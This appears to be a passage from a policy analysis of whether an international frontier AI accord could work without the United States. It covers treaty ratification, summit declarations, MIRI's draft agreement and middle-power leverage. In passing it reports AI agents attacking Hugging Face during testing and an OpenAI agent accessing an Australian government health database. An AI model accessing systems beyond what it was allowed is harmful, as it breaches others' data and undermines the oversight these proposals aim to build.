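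Governments' public statements suggest more ordinary causes. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its next steps were a pre-ratification analysis and work to align national law with the convention, according to the North Macedonian news site Meta.mk. Ukraine's parliament must approve ratification, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025). Even the European Union, which already had a detailed AI law, took twenty months. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A small government with no AI law could easily need longer.

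Earlier Council of Europe treaties were also slow to take effect. The Council's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect in 1985, though it too needed only five ratifications. Its cybercrime convention, which had the same entry-into-force rule as the AI convention, opened in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. The United States strongly supported that treaty but did not ratify it until 2006, after other states had brought it into force.

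The AI convention will take longer to enter into force than the cybercrime convention did, possibly in part because of the European Union's role. The first five states to ratify the cybercrime convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all of them except Albania are now EU members. The European Union ratified the AI convention on behalf of all 27 of its members, none of which has signed separately. The three ratifications that the convention needs from Council of Europe members will therefore probably have to come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed.

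Governments also have little reason to hurry, since they can pass the same protections without a treaty. American absence should not deter many of them, because the convention's benefits, like those of other human rights treaties, go mostly to people inside the countries that join. For the same reason, the convention is a poor test of whether governments would accept expensive limits on AI that American companies did not face.

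### Declarations with and without the United States

Governments have also adopted several non-binding texts. These are clearer evidence of whether other countries follow the United States, because governments had to take positions at about the same time.

| Text | United States | China | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Refused | Joined | About 60 joined; Britain refused |
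| Vote on the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour | 117 in favour in all; Paraguay against |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | 86 countries joined in all |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission |

The Paris declaration called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States did not sign. Most of its closest partners did, including France, India, Japan, Canada and Australia.

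Britain was the exception. Its government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain therefore found the declaration too weak, while Vance was worried about too much regulation. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons, which is doubtful because Vance had given a speech about them. Britain was also hoping to avoid American tariffs at the time, which gave it a motive to stay close to Washington, though this does not prove that the motive affected its decision.

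The United States was more isolated at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss their policies. When the Assembly approved the panel's forty members the following February, the United States objected that the panel exceeded the UN's role and forced a vote. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

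The panel still began its work. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, warned that traditional safeguards were failing. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it recommended several layers of protection, including limits on the tools that AI agents can use and ways to cut off agents that behave dangerously. One panel member is a Google DeepMind executive, so American opposition has not kept people at American companies from joining. But the 117 governments gave up almost nothing by voting for the panel, which can only advise. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can require a company to do anything.

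The United States and Britain did join the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation and focused much more on spreading AI's benefits than on restricting the technology. The American government evidently accepts some international texts on AI, but those it accepts commit it to little.

### A call for binding rules

More than twenty leaders asked for something much stronger in September 2026. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the 21st, the day before the UN's annual debate began. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates endorsed it, as did the president of the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

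In the Call, the leaders asked developers to test their models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want this testing to be mandatory, with governments coordinating their standards and sharing reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described these proposals as binding safety measures, but the Call is not binding, and it leaves the capability levels for later negotiation.

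Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 21-country initiative, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) therefore questioned the prospects for global rules on frontier AI. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at the launch. France and Japan do not always follow Washington, since both had signed the Paris declaration without the United States. President Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, though he also wanted more capacity to audit them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

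Britain's record matches the American one more closely. It stayed out in Paris, joined in New Delhi, did not endorse the Call, and signed the Council of Europe convention on the same day as the United States but has not ratified it. There are only four cases, and the two governments gave different reasons in Paris, so their interests could simply have coincided. But if any government is following the United States on AI, Britain is the most likely one.

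The leaders who endorsed the Call were willing to disagree publicly with the United States, and some had recent reasons to do so. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia could not have prevented this by joining a treaty without the United States, where OpenAI is based.

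Endorsing the Call was easy, though. Norway helped to launch it but had not ratified the AI convention, which it signed the day it opened for signature. Canada had not ratified the convention either, and Australia had not signed it, despite helping to draft it. These governments may care more about frontier AI than about the subjects the convention covers. Still, a government that has not ratified a mild treaty after two years has given little evidence that it would quickly ratify a demanding one.

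### American policy at the end of 2026

The American government has repeatedly rejected international limits on AI. On 14 September 2026, President Trump said that he would himself be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to *Trump rejects new AI guardrails* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Eight days later, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, and promised that the country would win in this field, according to *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026).

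On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objected to where discussion might lead, so his objection would apply to a modest first agreement as well as a strict one.

Trump repeated the position in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* printed "robust regulation" instead, which would be a wider objection. In both, he added that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management.

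At home, the administration has asked companies to act voluntarily. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that in October the White House called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling them.

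The accord shares the Call's aim of having outsiders check what developers do. It also covers several of the most important developers, which a treaty without the United States could not. But it gives other governments no rights. If a company drops its auditor, Norway or Australia cannot object that the United States has broken a promise to them.

Some American politicians want much stricter limits on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Foreign governments have some reason to think that American policy could change after an election, though her statement does not show that Congress is close to acting.

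### What Washington offers its partners

The administration does make agreements about AI with other countries when they suit its aims. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect sensitive technology and secure supply chains. A group like this could take the place of an AI treaty, as GATT took the place of the Havana Charter. The parallel is loose so far, because the declaration lacks the safety rules that the Call's supporters want.

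Other countries also depend on American systems. In June 2026 Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). The cut-off alarmed European governments, and EU leaders put AI sovereignty and international governance on the agenda for their November summit. It showed that the United States can withdraw something its allies want, as it did with military aid during its campaign over the International Criminal Court, though it is not known to have threatened to cut off access to stop a government from joining an AI agreement.

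The administration has preferred to talk directly with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). The two countries also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

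Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Other governments therefore cannot join the agreement or check what it requires. It also does not cover how companies in either country develop their models.

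## Whether a frontier AI accord could take hold without the United States

Without the United States, other governments could probably still agree to report serious AI incidents to one another and to test models before companies sell them. They could also agree to limit how powerful models may be, but the limit would not apply to the American companies that do most of the work of developing powerful models.

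### Where frontier AI comes from

American companies make the most powerful models, and the United States and China have a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, computing power and investment, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls China the only country besides the United States with "genuine frontier capability".

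It is harder to say how far behind China is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that advocates such a halt. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The American lead may have changed since 2025, and Winter-Levy and colleagues treat its future size as uncertain.

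Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The Indian Express reports that these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A country that loses access to American models therefore has an alternative, though a weaker one.

The hardware comes from more countries than the models do, but often from only one or two companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, and four equal ones score 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

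| Product or input | Score | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | About a dozen providers |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | A few global platforms |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | One firm does nearly 90 percent |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | nearly 9,800 | China produces almost all of it |
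| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | ASML (Netherlands) |

The index counts rival American companies as separate suppliers, so its low score for models does not mean that they come from many countries. Concentration by country matters more for a treaty, because one government can regulate all of those companies, and it is much higher.

### Why limits on development would achieve little

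Suppose forty countries ban the training of models above a certain size, and the United States doesn't join. American companies continue to train them. Developers in the forty countries have to stop, and their customers and researchers may move to the American companies.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies to fight such a ban. Developers in countries considering joining would face competitors without the same costs, so they would lobby their governments to stay out. The team warns that this reluctance "could be contagious". Members would also have to watch every country outside the agreement for secret projects, and at first only a few members would share the expense. Small countries would find this hardest to afford.

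These reasons to wait hold even for a government that doesn't care what Washington thinks, but they apply mainly to countries that would give something up by joining. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up almost nothing under a ban on training very large models, much as the landmine ban required little of countries without mines. If the accord needed only a fixed number of ratifications, these countries could bring it into force. The more likely failure would then be low coverage, with France and other countries that hope to compete staying out alongside the United States.

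Low coverage may also be worse for AI than for fishing. A catch limit that covers half the world's boats still saves some fish. But if the main danger is that some developer will build an AI system it cannot control, stopping all but one developer may only delay that. Partial coverage is more useful against lesser dangers, such as criminals using AI to attack computer networks, because each dangerous system that companies don't release is one fewer to defend against.

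### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids low coverage by starting with the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to move any group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

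Other countries could join, but on unequal terms. They could recommend amendments that only the Council could adopt, so a member might have to follow rules it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all countries to join because of American and Chinese influence. The incentives would be security and access to computing power for permitted uses, and economic sanctions would be considered if those failed.

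Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. The MIRI team also proposes banning imports of AI services from those countries. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against any country, member or not, that was trying to build superintelligence. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines.

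*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives other countries more say. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and makes most decisions by majority. Several deadlines run from the day the treaty enters into force, but its fifteen articles don't specify how countries join or how many must ratify. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would have to consent before the treaty took effect, which would give each of them, including the United States, a veto that may be unintended.

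The draft by Scher and colleagues could not operate without the United States, because China would be the only member of the Council and no run that needed American approval could go ahead. Scher and colleagues write that any viable agreement needs both countries. The MIRI team argues that an agreement can work with some countries outside it, but it has in mind a group that already includes the United States and China. Such a group could put great pressure on Brazil or France, but this is little evidence that Brazil and France could put similar pressure on the United States.

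### Should the United States protect its lead?

Some writers think the United States should not join an accord even if other states do. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that American leadership in AI is central to the country's security, and that rivals would use any limit on it to catch up or move ahead. They expect authoritarian governments either to stay out or to cheat. They favour talks about safety but oppose binding constraints on American developers.

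McBride and Thierer disagree with MIRI most about the possibility of cheating. They think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. But their draft also requires developers to hand over the code for medium-sized training runs and give inspectors supervised access to the data, so it faces the same objection.

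McBride and Thierer also expect the cost of training to fall quickly, which would make powerful systems affordable for more countries. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without seeking permission. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, which makes it even harder to verify.

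Another argument is that a lead gives the United States time to make its systems safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", but it also gives reasons to doubt his assumptions. China might start a war before the United States succeeded, an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and an American government might not treat safety as important. If the lead is only about six months, it also leaves little time for safety work.

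None of this proves that a limit both countries obeyed would be bad for the United States. The case for refusing is persuasive if China would cheat undetected, but much weaker if inspectors could catch it. Whether or not the argument is right, it matters to other governments, because an American administration that believes it will stay out of an accord and also treat foreign rules on American companies as a threat to the American lead.

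### What middle powers have proposed

In 2025 and 2026 several writers suggested what the "middle powers", meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, could do by themselves. In September Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. More than thirty political leaders had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

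LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies test models before release and accept independent audits. They also propose shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents. They want the countries to have a joint position ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

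Countries that join an accord could use access to their markets to get American developers to test their models, even if the US government opposes the rules. They probably could not use it to limit development. Suppose an American developer earns $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it in these countries. If testing costs $100 million, the developer will pay to keep those sales. But if the countries demand that it stop training larger models everywhere, and stopping would lose it $5 billion a year in sales to rivals, it will give up the $2 billion instead.

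Companies do not always comply, even with testing requirements. McBride and Thierer report that numerous AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers because of the EU's digital rules. Certification could make such refusals less likely if every member accepted the same certificate, because a company would have to pass one set of tests instead of twenty. The outside auditors that American companies promised the White House might be able to do some of the testing.

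Other proposals rely on middle powers' control of supplies that AI companies need. *A roadmap for AI middle powers* (Leicht, February 2025) suggests that these countries build their strategy around a bottleneck that AI companies cannot avoid. *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) describes Judith Dada's plan to pool what several countries have, including Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. No group of middle powers has seriously tried this.

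Most of these plans have a different purpose from a safety accord. Dada's coalition would bargain for access to the best American models. Winter-Levy and colleagues likewise recommend controlling a bottleneck mainly to stop Washington from cutting a country off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve "meaningful technological agency" by working together. A government that uses its influence to get the newest models has less left to slow their development, and may not want to slow it.

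### Could these levers survive American retaliation?

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers, which shows how the United States could retaliate. Winter-Levy and colleagues report that less than two weeks before the order, the company had extended access to its most advanced model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The American government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing a new model, and later lifted both restrictions.

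Washington has also begun to make partners choose between it and China. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in June and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation three weeks later. The State Department has since warned that countries "can't be trusted partners" in Pax Silica while supporting a "competing vision for super intelligence". Kazakhstan also endorsed the September call and has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. It would have a lot to lose if Washington decided to treat a safety accord as a competing vision.

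Carrying out American threats would hurt American companies, though, because they would lose foreign customers, some of them to Chinese models. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* argues that this competition gives countries such as India some leverage. A coalition that included the EU, Japan and India would be expensive to cut off, while a few small countries would be easier to pressure, as the shipping talks showed.

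Testing as a condition of market access could survive moderate pressure if the market was large and the tests were reasonable. It would be hard to sustain if Washington banned American developers from showing unreleased models to foreign evaluators, because a company that wanted to comply might be unable to. The members would then have to choose between dropping the requirement and doing without the models.

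Chip-making equipment is a less promising source of leverage than ASML's monopoly suggests. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' export-control talks and found that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage in isolation. One reason may be mutual dependence. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), American companies rely on Asian factories and memory, but equipment makers also rely on specialised parts from other countries, and governments can retaliate by restricting chips, design software and cloud services.

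Another weakness, according to Akimitsu, is that a supplier can do harm only by withholding one of these inputs, because each is such a small part of the final cost that raising its price hardly matters. That leaves the Netherlands or South Korea with a threat that is too large for most disputes. Carrying it out would hurt their own companies immediately, while American developers could keep using their existing chips until those wore out or became obsolete.

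Memory has the same problem, and one of its three makers, Micron, is American. A coalition of suppliers could at least share the burden of retaliation. Because each stage is hard to replace, one country could cut off the United States without every other supplier doing the same, but it would want firm promises of help from the rest.

Incident reporting is the safest of these levers because members would mostly exchange information about incidents in their own countries. Britain did not endorse the September call, yet it is considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). If a government that often stays close to Washington is willing to consider this, others should find it easier. The White House has itself asked companies to disclose incidents, so it would be awkward for it to punish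 countries for wanting the same information.

### Which obligations work without the United States

An accord could contain several kinds of obligation, and American absence matters more for some than for others.

| Obligation | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Useful, but misses what happens inside American companies | Useful, and covers most leading developers |
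| Testing before sale | Works if the members' market is large enough | Works for American models, but hardly for Chinese open-weight ones |
| Controls on chips and equipment | Weak, and expensive for suppliers | Strong at first, but may speed up Chinese production |
| Limits on training | Leave most frontier work untouched | Cover most of it, but only until China catches up |

Incident reporting benefits each member even if few others join. If an AI agent breaks into an Australian database and then tries the same method in Norway, an early warning helps the Norwegian government whether or not the United States is a party. But Australia can report only what it observes, and the explanation for the break-in may be in an American company's records. A failure during training may never become known abroad. Members could require companies to report more fully as a condition of selling in their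 markets, though this would bring back the risk of retaliation.

Testing has a similar gap. It can keep a hospital in Spain from buying an unsafe model, but it can't keep the developer from using that model in its own offices in California. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so rules about sales would not have prevented the attack.

Limits on training and controls on chips can take effect before a dangerous system exists, but they also depend most on US participation. The obligations that other countries can most easily agree on are still worth having, though they address the consequences of frontier development more than its speed.

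### A share of computing power or a count of states?

If an accord could take effect only once its members together held a minimum share of the world's AI computing power, the United States would probably have a veto. With a threshold of 55 percent, as in the Kyoto Protocol, it would have one if it held more than 45 percent.

Lowering the threshold may just give the veto to China instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60 percent of the world's computing power, China 20 percent and all other countries together 20 percent. Without the United States, the remaining countries could meet a threshold of up to 40 percent, but they would need China for anything above 20 percent. At 15 percent, the others could do without both powers, but any middle power with more than 5 percent could still block the accord. An accord without both powers would also cover at most a fifth of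 the world's computing power.

Negotiators would also have to decide which country's share each chip counts towards. Kazakhstan plans a "data centre valley" under its deal involving Nvidia. The chips there would count towards Kazakhstan's share if the clause went by location, but some might count as American if it went by the nationality of the company using them. Counting by location would make the threshold easier to meet without the United States, but partly by including chips that American companies controlled.

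The figures would also go out of date quickly. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, which gave Russia a veto long after its emissions had fallen. Companies are building data centres so fast that a table from 2026 could be badly wrong by the time enough countries had ratified. Updating the table every year would make it more accurate, but a government could then gain or lose a veto while other countries were still ratifying.

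If the accord needed only a fixed number of ratifications, such as twenty, the countries behind the September call could supply them, and no single state could keep it from taking effect. That would be a sensible rule for incident reporting and testing. A testing agreement could also require its members to account for a certain share of spending on AI services, because companies comply to keep valuable customers.

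Limits on training need a different clause. The ten-state example showed that once an absent leader is large enough, no clause can make joining worthwhile for the rest. But a government may still want to show that it would accept limits if the leading powers did. The accord could put training limits in a separate protocol that took effect only when the United States and China had both ratified it. Either country could block the protocol, but the reporting and testing rules would take effect without them. Other countries could ratify the protocol early at no risk, and Washington would know how many were ready to accept limits alongside it.

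The Indian Express proposes a similar division by subject, with national laws, shared thresholds for testing and compulsory incident reports, and international inspection only for the most capable systems. It does not expect the plan to succeed without China.

### If China stayed out instead

An accord that included the United States but not China would cover most leading developers. Its limits on training would have a real effect, but perhaps a short one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. McBride and Thierer's argument is most convincing in this case, because the United States would be giving up its lead to the only country able to take it.

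Controls on chips could lengthen that period. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would control nearly every important step in making advanced chips. The MIRI team says China is trying to reproduce each step but making slow progress. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck can middle powers break it* cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells. The prototype was not yet commercially viable. Outside pressure may have encouraged the effort, so the controls could weaken themselves over time. China could also withhold gallium, which would hurt chip-makers in the member countries.

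Testing would be somewhat less effective for open-weight models because they can spread without being sold. A Chinese developer can put one on the internet, and a company in Kenya can download it and run it on its own computers. Kenya could ban its banks from using uncertified models, but it could not remove the copies. An American developer that sells access to a model on its own servers is much easier to regulate.

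Incident reports would not cover Chinese developers, although the United States and China have agreed to set up their own channel for incidents. According to the Tribune, the two countries have no shared definition of an AI incident. Other governments could make a modest contribution by writing one into their accord, which they could do without anyone's permission. The United States and China could then use the definition without joining.

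The Indian Express draws a more pessimistic lesson from talks on cyberattacks. UN experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on eleven voluntary norms. The next round ended in deadlock, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. The newspaper concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part. But those talks worked by consensus, so any participating adversary could block an agreement. Willing countries can avoid that by writing a treaty among themselves, though it would not bind an adversary that stayed out.

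If both the United States and China stayed out, the middle powers would still have incident reporting and a weaker form of testing, but almost no frontier development of their own to limit. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) describes smaller nations as already "dangerously dependent" and predicts that American and Chinese dominance in AI will make this worse. It also says that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November, so there is little sign that the two leading powers will write an agreement others could join.

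### How far the Havana comparison goes

The Havana Charter comparison fits best for an accord that limits training. In both cases a government would restrict itself in return for restrictions by others, and because the United States has the most to contribute, other countries would gain little without it. Pax Silica could also serve as a substitute for the accord, as GATT did for the Charter. However, GATT never made its members choose, and the State Department's warning suggests that Pax Silica might.

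But governments in 1949 were waiting because they thought Congress might approve the Havana Charter, which the United States had proposed and its president supported. Nobody expects the present administration to submit a frontier AI accord to the Senate. A government that waits now is waiting for a different president, so it has less reason to postpone rules that would help it in the meantime. The Rome Statute is the better precedent, since other countries ratified it after American reluctance was clear.

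Frontier AI also has few developers, whereas trade takes place among millions of firms, so a useful trade charter needed many countries. An AI accord that bound only the governments of the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development. An agreement between those two would therefore be unusually valuable, and even a large agreement would be unusually weak without them.

Delay would also matter more for an AI accord than it did for the Charter, whose supporters lost some trade over two years. Two years is about four times the estimated gap between American and Chinese developers, and a limit agreed at the start of that period might apply to systems nobody was still building by the end. An accord would need a way to change its technical limits without a new round of ratifications. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes for thirty days, but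 governments may hesitate to give an official that much power.

Because of security rivalry, a frontier AI accord would resemble the landmine ban after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Staying outside a limit on AI might give a country a military advantage, rather than the extra sales it could make by staying outside the Charter. Members that felt threatened could leave, as Poland and Finland left the landmine ban. Even governments that disliked the technology might decide they needed it.

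The most hopeful difference from the Charter is that companies could carry out part of an AI accord themselves. An AI developer can test its models and report its failures even if its government has not ratified the accord, whereas only governments could lower tariffs in 1948. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned the Security Council about the dangers of their technology, and they may prefer one set of international tests to many national ones. Their cooperation would still depend on Washington, because an order in June was enough to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.
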